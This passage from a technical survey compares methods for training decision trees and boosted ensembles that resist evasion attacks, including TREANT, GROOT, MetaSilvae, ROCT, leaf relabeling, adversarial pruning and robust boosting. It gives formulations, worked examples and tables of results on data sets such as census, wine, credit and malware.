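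Training each tree separately also overestimates the attacker. Suppose three trees each depend on a different feature, and the attacker's budget allows a change to only one of those features. The attacker can fool any one tree but can flip only one of the three votes, so the forest is safe. TREANT gives the attacker a fresh budget for every tree, so it may avoid all three features, which can reduce accuracy on clean data without making the forest any safer. Calzavara and colleagues accept this as the conservative choice and leave training that accounts for the whole forest to future work.

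### Results against rule-based attackers

The journal version covers four classification tasks: predicting high income, good wine, credit-card default and malware. Calzavara and colleagues chose the features the attacker could change after looking at which ones the models relied on.

| Data set | Examples | Changes the attacker can make (cost) | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| census | 45,222 | Three categorical answers (1 each), one education level lower (20), up to \$2,000 more capital gain (50), up to 4 more working hours a week (100) | 30 to 120 |
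| wine | 6,497 | Small steps in alcohol (20), residual sugar (30), volatile acidity (30) and free sulfur dioxide (50) | 20 to 100 |
| credit | 30,000 | Repayment status, one bill, credit limit (10 each) | 10 to 60 |
| malware | 47,580 | Add any of three function calls (20 each) | 20 to 60 |

They present these attackers mainly as a way to test the models, and say that real users would need rules for their own setting.

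Ordinary ensembles did badly. On the wine dataset, an attacker with half the largest budget reduced both forests and boosted trees to nearly random guessing. To compare defenses, Calzavara and colleagues wrote their own versions of adversarial boosting and of Chen and colleagues' four-case method. Their adversarial boosting is stronger than the original because it finds the worst altered example exactly instead of greedily. The table shows the ROC AUC under attack, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The attacker has the largest budget, which the learners trained for.

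| Data set | Adversarial boosting | Four-case method | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| census | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| wine | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| credit | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Against the weakest attackers, the three methods are within about 0.02 of each other on every data set, so TREANT's advantage is against strong attackers. The 2019 preprint reports an improvement of roughly 10% to 20% against the strongest attacker, where the 20% is the gain over adversarial boosting on credit. In the journal version, the gain over the better of the two rivals is about 12% on census, 5% on wine, 3% on credit and zero on malware.

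Part of TREANT's advantage over adversarial boosting may come from its use of a forest. In the same tests, ordinary forests were usually harder to evade than ordinary boosted trees, which is why Calzavara and colleagues built on forests. On the credit dataset, TREANT's accuracy under attack is 0.81, compared with 0.78 for a model that predicts no default for everyone.

TREANT is useful when the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, because its forests trained for a small budget did almost as well against the strongest attacker as those trained for the full budget. The performance of both rival methods rose and fell unpredictably with the training budget.

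The reason seems to be that TREANT mostly avoids features that the attacker can change. On wine it barely uses residual sugar and volatile acidity, though alcohol remains important even though the attacker can raise it. On credit it barely uses the attackable features at all. The comparison should therefore include an ordinary forest trained without the attackable features. On credit, such a forest might do about as well as TREANT with much less computation.

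### Running costs

TREANT took about three times as long to train as Calzavara and colleagues' version of the four-case method on wine, and about as long on credit. Solving for the leaf values took 20% to 30% of the time. Raising the budget from 20 to 100 on wine increased the number of altered examples from about four times the size of the data set to about nine times, but hardly changed the training time, because the learner only needs attacks on the feature it is testing.

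These ratios compare TREANT with another slow program. According to Vos and Verwer, TREANT's training time grows with the square of the number of training points $n$, whereas an ordinary tree needs about $n\log n$ steps. For 30,000 points, $n^2$ is about 2,000 times $n\log n$. In 2020, they reported that GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT, a smaller gap than in their 2021 summary.

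Vos and Verwer also criticise TREANT for computing all possible attacks in advance, which takes exponential time. The journal version of the TREANT paper describes a more efficient implementation that generates attacks as the tree grows. With at most one rule per feature, it can decide in constant time whether a given point can cross a given threshold. With several rules per feature, the worst-case time is still exponential in the ratio of the budget to the lowest rule cost.

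### Were Chen and colleagues' trees easy to evade?

Calzavara and colleagues correctly object that the four cases do not cover every attack and that the attacker can change plans as the tree grows. The 2019 preprint adds that the resulting models are very easy to evade and do consistently worse than adversarial boosting.

The evidence for this last claim is mixed. On census, the preprint's table gives the four-case method a higher ROC AUC than adversarial boosting at two of the four budgets (0.871 against 0.827, and 0.855 against 0.825). In the journal version, the four-case method's ROC AUC rose from 0.613 to 0.72 on credit at the largest budget, and from 0.553 to 0.71 on wine at budget 100. The figures for the other two methods changed little or not at all, so the increase probably comes from how Calzavara and colleagues implemented or tuned the four-case method. In the journal version,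 they claim only that it is more fragile than adversarial boosting in some cases. The collapse on census, to 0.53 at the largest budget, appears in both versions.

The two papers also tested against different attackers. Chen and colleagues designed their method for the L∞ box and tested it on images and numerical tables. Calzavara and colleagues adapted it to an attacker whose budget allows only a few changes to a few chosen features. Their rules can't express the L∞ box, so they could not test Chen and colleagues' trees against the attacker those trees were designed for. Where Chen and colleagues measured the exact minimal distortion, their gains hold even against an attacker who knows the defense.

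Vos and Verwer's comparison of single trees under the L∞ box is closer to a neutral test. The four-case method came within about two percentage points of TREANT, so the weaknesses that Calzavara and colleagues identify did little harm on those data sets. GROOT, which does not enforce attack invariance, matched TREANT. Such shallow trees have few later splits that could give the attacker a better option. TREANT's ban on testing an attackable feature twice on a path may also have cancelled some of the benefit of attack invariance, since every feature is attackable under the box.

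### Evolving whole trees

The constraints in TREANT are needed because the learner judges one split at a time. Ranzato and Zanella (2021), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, judge whole trees instead. Their program, MetaSilvae, keeps a population of trees, combines and mutates them, and favours those with the highest fitness,

$$\varphi(t) = 0.9 \cdot \text{accuracy}(t) + 0.1 \cdot \text{stability}(t),$$

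measured on the training set, where stability also counts wrong predictions that no allowed change can alter. With these weights, it pays to misclassify one more point only if more than nine others become stable.

Ranzato and Zanella compute stability with Silva, a verifier that sends the whole box around an input down the tree and collects every leaf the box can reach. The result is exact for L∞ boxes. Checking only the new part of a tree would not be enough, because that part can be stable when the whole tree is not. For example, a tree might predict $a$ if $x_1 \le 0$, and otherwise predict $b$ if $x_2 \le 0$ and $a$ if $x_2 > 0$. If the attacker can move $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between −1 and 0, the right subtree always predicts $b$, but the whole tree can predict either class.

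Starting from trees with a single leaf, MetaSilvae repeats these steps for 100 generations, or 500 on the diabetes data:

1. Copy the fittest tree unchanged into the next generation, so that the best fitness never falls.
2. Draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
3. Replace a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree of the other, and remove any branches that no input can reach any more.
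4. With some probability, mutate the new tree. The program walks down from the root, preferring branches with more mixed classes, and splits the leaf it reaches in the way that most improves the fitness of the whole tree. In one variant it may instead prune a subtree on the way, most often where the classes are already well separated.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the next generation is full.

Step 4 is slow because the verifier checks the whole tree for every candidate split, so MetaSilvae limits how many it tries at once and postpones the rest. Training a single tree took no more than 29 seconds on most data sets, about two minutes on Sensorless, and about an hour on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where each forest has 50 trees. Ranzato and Zanella trained trees in parallel on a cluster of 15 machines.

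Across eleven data sets, the evolved models had an average stability of 74.0%, compared with 19.8% for ordinary random forests, and an average accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 94.7%. A single tree was enough for all but the two ten-class image tasks. Ranzato and Zanella also compared their models with robust boosted trees from Chen and colleagues and from Andriushchenko and Hein, whose method bounds the worst-case loss. The figures for the boosted trees come from Andriushchenko and Hein's paper because Silva can't verify boosted trees.

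| Data set | Adversarial accuracy: Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein | MetaSilvae | Leaves: Andriushchenko and Hein | MetaSilvae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 86.9% | 93.4% | 89.1% | 80 | 4 |
| cod-rna | 75.8% | 78.7% | 88.3% | 913 | 85 |
| diabetes | 59.7% | 64.3% | 59.1% | 79 | 83 |
| MNIST, 1 vs. 5 | 97.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 3,258 | 30 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 93.1% | 96.2% | 88.1% | 3,777 | 76 |
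| Fashion-MNIST | 34.9% | 76.8% | 44.8% | 97,279 | 119,986 |

The small trees are the most useful result. A single readable tree with 30 leaves classifies 93.1% of the 1s and 5s correctly under every allowed change, and the boosted model with a hundred times as many leaves is only 5.6 points better. On cod-rna, the evolved tree beats both boosted models in adversarial accuracy and clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it falls 32 points short of Andriushchenko and Hein's model and is larger. Ranzato and Zanella report that all three methods have about the same average fitness, but accuracy has nine times the weight of stability in fitness, so a large difference in robustness barely changes it.

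The search is random, so the result can depend on the seed. Ranzato and Zanella trained each model 1,000 times. Accuracy mostly stayed within five points of the median, but on the ionosphere dataset, where the reported model has 84.4% stability, a quarter of the runs produced trees with stability below 30%. A user can train several trees and keep the best one, but should choose it on data separate from the test set.

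MetaSilvae can only train against attackers that its verifier, Silva, can handle. According to *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020), Silva needs a simple mathematical description of the attacker's changes, such as a distance. That paper instead converts the tree and the attacker into a small computer program and analyses the program, which also works for attackers defined by rules and budgets. But according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), this analysis is not complete, so it can fail to certify a safe input. A genetic learner that relied on it would sometimes reject good trees.

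Later work also evolves the attacks. The *CoEvoRDT AAAI2024 poster* (2024) treats trees and input changes as opposing strategies in a zero-sum game. Its program keeps a mixture of strong trees and strong attacks from past generations and tests new ones against them. On ionosphere, ordinary trees scored 0.094, MetaSilvae's 0.075, GROOT's 0.061 and the new method's 0.052 (lower is better). In this rerun, MetaSilvae's evolved trees from 2021 therefore did worse than GROOT's, which take far less computation to train.

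## Optimal robust trees and the limit set by overlapping classes

Neither the greedy nor the evolutionary learners have a proven bound on how close their trees are to the best possible tree. Two calculations help to judge them. One gives an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy that any classifier can reach on a data set. The other finds the best tree of a fixed depth by giving the whole problem to a solver.

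### A cap on adversarial accuracy

If the perturbation sets of a benign and a malicious point overlap, an attacker can turn both points into the same input. A classifier gives that input one label, so it can be robustly correct on at most one of the two points. The conflict graph has a vertex for every training point and an edge between every such pair. Under the L∞ box, two points of different classes share an edge if they differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on every feature.

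A matching is a set of edges that have no points in common. Any classifier fails on at least one end of each edge, and in a matching these failures fall on different points. A matching with $m$ edges among $n$ points therefore forces at least $m$ errors, so

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

Vos and Verwer (2022) proved this bound for two-class problems in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had used a similar matching in 2018 to train robust nearest-neighbour classifiers.

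For example, take seven points on a line with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The benign points are at 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the malicious points are at 2.5, 4.8 and 8. Points of different classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart, which gives the edges 2–2.5, 3–2.5 and 4.8–5. The first two edges share the point 2.5, so the largest matching has two edges and the cap is 5/7.

With two classes, some classifier always reaches the cap. By Kőnig's theorem, the smallest set of points that touches every edge (a minimum vertex cover) has as many points as the largest matching. Removing those $m$ points leaves no conflicts, so a classifier can label the whole perturbation set of every other point correctly. In the example, the points 2.5 and 5 form such a cover, and a single threshold at 3.9 is robustly correct on the other five.

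The cap can't fall below the share of the more common class, because a matching has at most as many edges as the smaller class has points. The cap also depends on the sample, and a small sample with many features may have few conflicts because its points are far apart. On cylinder-bands, with 277 points and 37 features, a radius of 0.1 didn't lower the cap at all. On a blood-donation data set with four features, the same radius lowered the cap to the share of the more common class, so no model could beat a constant prediction on that data set.

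### When robustness costs clean accuracy

Two conflicting points don't always force a loss of clean accuracy. If they are between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ apart, their boxes overlap but neither point lies inside the other's box. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and points at 0 and 0.8, a threshold at 0.6 classifies both correctly and is robust at 0 but not at 0.8, so the conflict reduces only adversarial accuracy.

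If two points of different classes are at most $\epsilon$ apart, each lies inside the other's box, so a classifier that is robust on one must misclassify the other even without an attack. In the example, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 7/7 therefore fails under attack at 2, 2.5, 3, 4.8 and 5, and its adversarial accuracy is at most 2/7. The threshold at 3.9 achieves 5/7 on both clean and adversarial accuracy.

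If all points of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the graph has no edges and the cap is 1. The boxes don't overlap, so a tree with enough splits can classify every sample point correctly with and without an attack. A tree with only a few splits may still have to trade accuracy without an attack against accuracy under attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, worked out the same trade-off for the whole population of inputs. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy, known as the Bayes optimal classifier, predicts the most likely class at every input. For a radius $r$, Yang and colleagues define an $r$-optimal classifier, which has the highest adversarial accuracy instead. It solves

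$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_C}\ \sum_{j=1}^{C} \int_{S_j} p(y=j \mid x)\, d\mu(x) \quad \text{subject to } d(S_j, S_{j'}) \ge 2r \text{ for } j \ne j',$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs and $S_j$ is the region in which the classifier robustly predicts class $j$. The regions must be $2r$ apart because, on the way from one to the other, the prediction has to stay the same for a distance $r$ from each end. With $r=0$ the constraint disappears and the solution is the Bayes optimal classifier.

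Clean and adversarial accuracy can conflict even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are malicious exactly when they lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A classifier that labels this strip correctly has a clean accuracy of 1. With $r = 0.1$, an attacker can push every malicious input out of the strip and every benign input within 0.1 of it inside, which reduces adversarial accuracy to 0.7. A classifier that always predicts "benign" has a clean and adversarial accuracy of 0.9. This constant classifier is the $r$-optimal one, because a classifier that is robust on even one malicious input loses at least 0.3 in adversarial accuracy on benign inputs and gains at most 0.1 on malicious ones.

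### Solving for the best tree

Greedy learners can miss good trees even when the classes are far apart. Suppose four groups of points lie at the corners of a square, with the same class at diagonally opposite corners. Any first split leaves both sides evenly mixed, so a greedy learner finds no improvement, even though two levels of splits would classify every point correctly. GROOT and TREANT both failed on data like this.

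Vos and Verwer introduced ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees) along with the bound. The method chooses all splits and leaf labels together. With two classes and the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, a point is an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label, so the min-max problem becomes a single minimisation.

For a tree of fixed depth, the solver chooses these variables:

- $a_{jm}$ is 1 if node $m$ tests feature $j$.
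- $b_m$ is the threshold at node $m$.
- $c_t$ is the class that leaf $t$ predicts.
- $s_{im0}$ and $s_{im1}$ are 1 if the attacker can send point $i$ left or right at node $m$.
- $e_i$ is 1 if the attacker can make the tree misclassify point $i$.

If the attacker can lower the features by $\Delta^l$ and raise them by $\Delta^r$, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & \textstyle\sum_i e_i\\
\text{s.t. } & \textstyle\sum_j a_{jm} = 1\\
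& (X_i - \Delta^l)\cdot a_m \le b_m \ \Rightarrow\ s_{im0} = 1\\
& (X_i + \Delta^r)\cdot a_m > b_m \ \Rightarrow\ s_{im1} = 1\\
& \text{all } s \text{ on the path to leaf } t \text{ are } 1 \text{ and } c_t \ne y_i \ \Rightarrow\ e_i = 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The product with $a_m$ selects the value of the feature that node $m$ tests. The formulation needs no constraint to set $s$ to 0, because an unnecessary path can only add errors and the solver minimises them.

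Without an attack, thresholds of 3.9 and 3.4 both misclassify only the points 2.5 and 5 of the seven. But the box around the benign point 3 extends to 3.5, so with a threshold of 3.4, both $s$ variables for that point are 1. One of its paths then ends in the malicious leaf, and it becomes a third error. The solver therefore chooses 3.9, which makes two errors under attack. This equals the size of the matching, which proves that no tree of any depth can make fewer errors under attack on these points.

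Vos and Verwer formulated the problem for Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs, and for a MaxSAT solver, which works with yes/no variables. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy all hard clauses and tries to satisfy as many soft clauses as possible. Here each point has one soft clause, which is satisfied if the point is not an error. MaxSAT can't handle a continuous threshold, so this version has a yes/no variable for each candidate value. For depth $d$, $n$ points and $p$ features, the number of constraints grows as $2^d n$ with continuous thresholds and as $2^d np$ with yes/no ones. The worst-case solving time is exponential for both.

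They tested six versions, two of which start Gurobi from a GROOT tree. In a short conference summary, Vos and Verwer (2022) add that the conflict graph can speed up solving. For example, if points $i$ and $j$ conflict, the program can include the constraint $e_i + e_j \ge 1$, which rules out impossible solutions early.

### How close the trees came to the cap

Vos and Verwer compared the methods on eight data sets with 277 to 6,497 points. Each method had 30 minutes and one processor core per fit, and cross-validation chose the depth. They used the cap to choose three radii per data set, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way down to the share of the more common class. (Gerlach and colleagues' remark that earlier work chose radii arbitrarily therefore doesn't apply to this study.)

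Over the 24 combinations, the mean adversarial accuracy on test data was 0.388 for ordinary trees, 0.692 for TREANT, 0.726 for GROOT, and between 0.714 and 0.735 for the six versions of ROCT. The best version of ROCT started from GROOT's tree and improved on GROOT by less than one percentage point on average, while each mean had a standard error of 1.5 points. TREANT often ran out of time, and in those cases Vos and Verwer used the score of a constant prediction instead.

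The table shows the middle radius for six of the data sets. The cap is approximately halfway between 1 and the share of the more common class.

| Data set | ε | More common class | Cap | Ordinary tree | GROOT | Best ROCT version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 0.09 | 0.555 | 0.78 | 0.589 | 0.684 | 0.720 |
| breast-cancer | 0.39 | 0.650 | 0.83 | 0.073 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| cylinder-bands | 0.28 | 0.643 | 0.82 | 0.000 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
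| diabetes | 0.07 | 0.651 | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| ionosphere | 0.28 | 0.641 | 0.82 | 0.169 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| wine | 0.03 | 0.633 | 0.82 | 0.541 | 0.662 | 0.662 |

The trees came close to the cap on breast-cancer and ionosphere. A score can exceed the cap because a test set can have fewer conflicts than the full data. On diabetes, GROOT and ROCT did no better than a constant prediction at any of the three radii, and on wine they did only slightly better. Their distance from the cap on these two datasets may be partly because the cap allows a classifier to fit every label in the sample, including noise that no model could predict on new data. ROCT's largest gain in the table, on cylinder-bands, was six of 56 test inputs.

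On the training data, where sampling has no effect on the comparison, GROOT's adversarial accuracy was usually within 5% of the optimal tree's. It was at least 92% of the optimum in all cases but one, where it was about 87%. In some cases, optimal trees of depth 1 or 2 reached the limit set by overlapping classes. For most data sets, the solver proved optimality only up to depth 2, and for some up to depth 4, so there is little evidence on how far deeper greedy trees fall short of the optimum. Vos and Verwer recommend ROCT for data sets of up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

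### One budget for the whole data set

*Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) also solves for the best tree of a given depth, but for distribution shifts rather than attacks. Its examples are surveys in public health and social work, where answers shift because someone rewords a question or a different interviewer asks it. Because nobody is trying to fool the model, it would be too pessimistic to assume that every record changes in the worst way at once.

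Their perturbation set covers the data set as a whole. The features are whole numbers, a change of $\xi_f^i$ to feature $f$ of record $i$ costs $\gamma_f^i$ per step, and all records share one budget:

$$\sum_i \sum_f \gamma_f^i\,|\xi_f^i| \le \epsilon.$$

This $\epsilon$ limits the total change across all records, rather than the change to each one. Suppose a tree classifies four records correctly, and the smallest changes that would make it misclassify them have sizes 1, 1, 2 and 5. If $\epsilon = 5$, the worst shift makes the tree misclassify the first three. The conflict-graph cap doesn't apply here, because $\epsilon$ may be too small for an attacker to exploit every conflict.

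The user estimates the probability $\rho$ that a recorded value stays the same, which sets the cost per step at $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. The budget is $-n\log\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller $\lambda$ gives a more conservative model. With 1,000 records, $\rho = 0.9$ for every value and $\lambda = 0.9$, the budget is 105 and each step costs 2.3, so the tree must withstand any 45 one-step changes. With $\lambda = 1$, the budget is zero and the method trains an ordinary optimal tree.

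ROCT writes down every constraint at the start. Justin and colleagues would need one constraint for each possible shift of the whole data set, which is far too many, so they add constraints only when the solver needs them:

1. The solver proposes a tree and a claimed number $t$ of records that stay correct. At the start, the only limit on $t$ is the number of records.
2. A separate routine computes the cheapest misclassifying change for each record, sorts the records by cost, and flips them from the cheapest up until the budget runs out.
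3. If fewer than $t$ records stay correct, the routine adds a constraint that rules out the claim, and the solver continues.
4. When no claim fails and the solver can find no better tree, the tree is optimal.

Step 2 is fast because the routine only checks each record against each leaf and sorts the costs. Justin and colleagues also added constraints that stop a record from counting as correct if the tree misclassifies it before any shift, which made solving about ten times faster.

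An optimal tree trained to be robust to shifts gained up to 12.48% in worst-case accuracy and up to 4.85% in average accuracy under shifts, compared with an optimal tree trained without regard to them. These are the largest gains across the data sets and shifts tested, and typical gains were smaller.

They also show how much the definition of robustness matters. An earlier method by Bertsimas and co-authors requires the tree's prediction for each training point to stay the same under every allowed change. In an example with nine points and a radius of 1, the best tree under that rule misclassifies three points. Without the rule, the best tree lets the attacker flip its predictions for the two points next to its threshold and gets the other seven right.

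### Relabeling the leaves of a trained tree

Solving for the whole tree is slow because the solver has to choose the splits. If the splits are fixed and only the leaf labels can change, a matching gives the best answer in polynomial time. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, use this to repair trees after training:

1. Connect two points of different classes if the attacker can send both to the same leaf.
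2. Find a maximum matching in this graph, and from it a minimum vertex cover.
3. Set the points in the cover aside.
4. Give each leaf the class of the remaining points that can reach it. All of these points have the same class, because no edges are left.

Points whose perturbation sets overlap can always reach a common leaf, so this graph contains every edge of the conflict graph, and it can contain others. Suppose a tree with thresholds at 2.25, 2.75, 3.9, 4.9 and 6.5 classifies the seven points perfectly. The points 1 and 2.5 are too far apart to be in conflict, but both can reach the leaf below 2.25, so this graph connects them. The smallest cover still has two points, for example 2.5 and 5. The three leaves up to 3.9 become benign and the others malicious, which reduces the tree to a single split at 3.9. Its adversarial accuracy rises from 2/7 to 5/7, and its clean accuracy falls from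 7/7 to 5/7.

Vos and Verwer tested relabeling on ten data sets with radii from 0.005 to 0.1 and computed adversarial accuracy exactly. The single trees had a depth of at most 5, and the ensembles had 100 trees. The table gives averages over the ten data sets.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Adversarial accuracy, before | Adversarial accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
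| Single tree | 0.845 | 0.817 | 0.628 | 0.748 |
| Boosted trees | 0.863 | 0.805 | 0.557 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.612 | 0.760 |
| GROOT tree | – | – | 0.761 | 0.778 |
| GROOT forest | – | – | 0.737 | 0.799 |

Relabeled ordinary trees scored close to GROOT trees. Relabeling improved GROOT forests by about six points but helped single GROOT trees less, and on the ionosphere dataset it lowered their score from 0.892 to 0.889.

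Some of the gains came with large losses in clean accuracy. On qsar-biodegradation, a chemistry data set, relabeling raised the adversarial accuracy of boosted trees from 0.078 to 0.663 but lowered their clean accuracy from 0.872 to 0.663. The more common class makes up 66% of that data set, so the relabeled model almost certainly predicts it for every input. On wine, the clean accuracy of boosted trees fell from 0.774 to 0.494, well below the 0.63 that a constant prediction would reach. The proof of optimality covers the labels of one tree on its training points, not the combined output of many relabeled trees. On the two breast-cancer data sets, however, the adversarial accuracy of boosted trees rose by 6 and 22 points, and their clean accuracy also rose slightly.

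Relabeling a single tree takes seconds on the wine data, and ensembles take longer. Vos and Verwer also used the size of the matching as the score for choosing splits. The resulting trees were about as robust as relabeled GROOT trees, but training took more than an hour on 2,000 points.

### Removing conflicting points before training

Adversarial pruning, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the smallest set of training points that leaves all points of different classes more than $2r$ apart, then trains an ordinary model on the rest. This set is a minimum vertex cover of the conflict graph. With two classes, an algorithm can find it in $O(k\sqrt{n})$ time for $k$ edges. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

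Yang and colleagues view pruning as a way to approximate the $r$-optimal classifier from a finite sample. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust? (2020)* proves large-sample guarantees of this kind for nearest neighbours and related methods that classify by a weighted vote over training points. Even when the points are well separated, an ordinary tree learner can still choose a split that isn't robust, because its score ignores how far points lie from the threshold. With a benign point at $(0, 0)$ and a malicious one at $(1, 0.01)$, it may split the second feature at 0.005 instead of the first at 0.5.

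The tests covered nine two-class data sets and used $r = 0.3$ both for pruning and for the robust splits of Chen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues measured the ratio of the mean distortion for a defended model to that for an undefended model, over 100 correctly classified test inputs. The distortions are exact for single trees.

| Data set | Tree, robust splits | Tree, pruning | Forest, robust splits | Forest, pruning |
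|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 5.86 | 2.37 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| covtype | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| diabetes | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| fourclass | 1.23 | 3.04 | 1.92 | 3.59 |
| MNIST, 1 vs. 7 | 3.97 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

Pruning did better than robust splits on six of the nine data sets for trees and on seven for forests. The distortions for forests are only upper bounds. For the image data, Yang and colleagues compressed the pixels to 25 features, because any two different black-and-white images are at L∞ distance 1 and the conflict graph would carry no information. Their distortions on images therefore measure changes in the compressed features, not in the pixels.

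A radius of 0.3 is very large for some of these data sets, because it puts two points in conflict whenever they differ by at most 60% of the range on every feature. On diabetes, GROOT and ROCT could not beat a constant prediction even at 0.05, so pruning at 0.3 probably removes most of the smaller class. A tree trained on the remaining points would predict the more common class almost everywhere, which by itself raises the mean distortion.

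At small radii, by contrast, pruning removes almost nothing because few points are in conflict. In the tests of Vos and Verwer, it left the adversarial accuracy of single trees unchanged on six of ten data sets. The average was 0.626 with pruning, 0.628 without it, and 0.748 with relabeling.

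## Boosting with a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss

TREANT and the optimal trees minimise a single tree's loss under attack. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, and one change to an input can alter many of those outputs. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein showed how to train boosted models against the worst change to the whole sum. Their learner computes the worst-case loss exactly for stumps. For deeper trees it uses an upper bound on that loss, unlike the four-case heuristic of Chen and colleagues, which gives a lower bound.

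### The worst case for a sum of stumps

Each stump tests one feature and the L∞ box limits each feature independently, so a program can find the lowest total of the stumps on each feature separately and add the results.

Take the input (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to the positive class, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and three stumps:

- Stump 1 gives +0.6 if $x_1 \ge 0.45$ and −0.2 otherwise.
- Stump 2 gives −0.4 if $x_1 \ge 0.55$ and +0.3 otherwise.
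- Stump 3 gives +0.5 if $x_2 \ge 0.3$ and −0.9 otherwise.

The score is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the prediction is correct. The attacker can move $x_1$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves three cases.

| $x_1$ | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The lowest sum is 0.1. The attacker can't push $x_2$ below 0.4, so stump 3 always gives 0.5. The exact worst-case score is therefore $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$, and no attack within the radius succeeds.

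A cruder calculation adds up the lowest value each stump can reach, which gives −0.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.1. The input is safe, but this negative bound doesn't prove it. The bound is too low because $x_1$ would have to be below 0.45 for stump 1 to reach its lowest value and at least 0.55 for stump 2 to reach its own. Merging the two stumps on $x_1$ would remove this error. Chen and colleagues use the same quick bound for verification.

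### Adding a stump to the ensemble

Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss $L = e^{-yF(x)}$, where $F$ is the ensemble's score and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The loss always falls as $yF(x)$ rises, so the worst attack is the one that makes $yF$ lowest:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(yF(x+\delta)) = L\Big(\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta)\Big).$$

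The example input has a loss of 0.25 without an attack and 0.55 under attack. The cruder bound on the loss under attack is 1.11, so a learner that relied on it would give this point about twice the weight it should.

In each round, the learner keeps the existing stumps and looks for a new one that adds $w_l$ to the score on the left of a threshold and $w_l + w_r$ on the right. The worst case on all other features stays the same, so the learner can reuse it. On the feature that the new stump tests, it needs the lowest sum of the existing stumps on each side of the threshold. Suppose the new stump splits $x_1$ at 0.5. The existing stumps on $x_1$ can reach 0.1 to the left of 0.5 and 0.2 to the right, and stump 3 adds 0.5 in both cases. The worst-case score of the example input becomes

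$$\min(0.6 + w_l,\ \ 0.7 + w_l + w_r).$$

With $w_l = 0$, a new stump can therefore lower the score on the right by up to 0.1 without making this input easier to attack. Under the cruder bound, any negative $w_r$ would count as making it easier to attack.

The minimum of several linear functions is concave, and a convex, decreasing loss turns it into a convex function of $w_l$ and $w_r$. The sum over all training points is also convex, so for a given threshold the learner can find the best pair of values without getting stuck in a local minimum. It alternates between computing $w_l$ from a formula and finding $w_r$ by repeatedly halving an interval.

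The learner tries thresholds just outside $x_{ij} - \epsilon$ and $x_{ij} + \epsilon$ for every training point $i$, and if a range of thresholds has the same loss, it takes the middle. It tries up to $2n$ thresholds per feature and passes over all $n$ points for each one, so with $T$ stumps it takes $O(n^2\,T\log T)$ time per feature. Each added stump minimizes the exact loss under attack given the earlier stumps, but boosting is still greedy because it never revises those earlier stumps.

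### From stumps to trees

For deeper trees, computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the sum of each tree's separate worst case. A program can compute this sum by visiting every leaf once. In the next round, each training point has a fixed weight, $e^{-\tilde G}$, where $\tilde G$ is this sum over the earlier trees. The learner grows the new tree greedily, one split at a time.

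For a given threshold, the learner considers separately the case where the right leaf has the higher value and the case where the left leaf does. If the right leaf is higher, the attacker sends the movable positive points to the left and the movable negative points to the right. This fixes where every point goes, and as long as the result respects the assumed order, the best value of a leaf is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P}{N},$$

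where $P$ and $N$ are the total weights of the positive and negative points that end up there.

Suppose a threshold separates five negative points on the left from five positive points on the right, all with weight 1, and the attacker can move one point of each class across it. In ordinary training both leaves are pure, so the formula gives infinite leaf values. Andriushchenko and Hein limit all leaf values to the range from −1 to 1, which they also found to have a useful regularising effect. With leaf values of −1 and +1, the total loss is 3.68 without an attack and 8.38 under attack. Robust training computes the leaf values as if the two movable points had crossed, so each leaf contains four points of one class and one of the other, and the values are −0.69 and +0.69. This raises the loss without an attack to 5 and lowers the loss under attack to 8.

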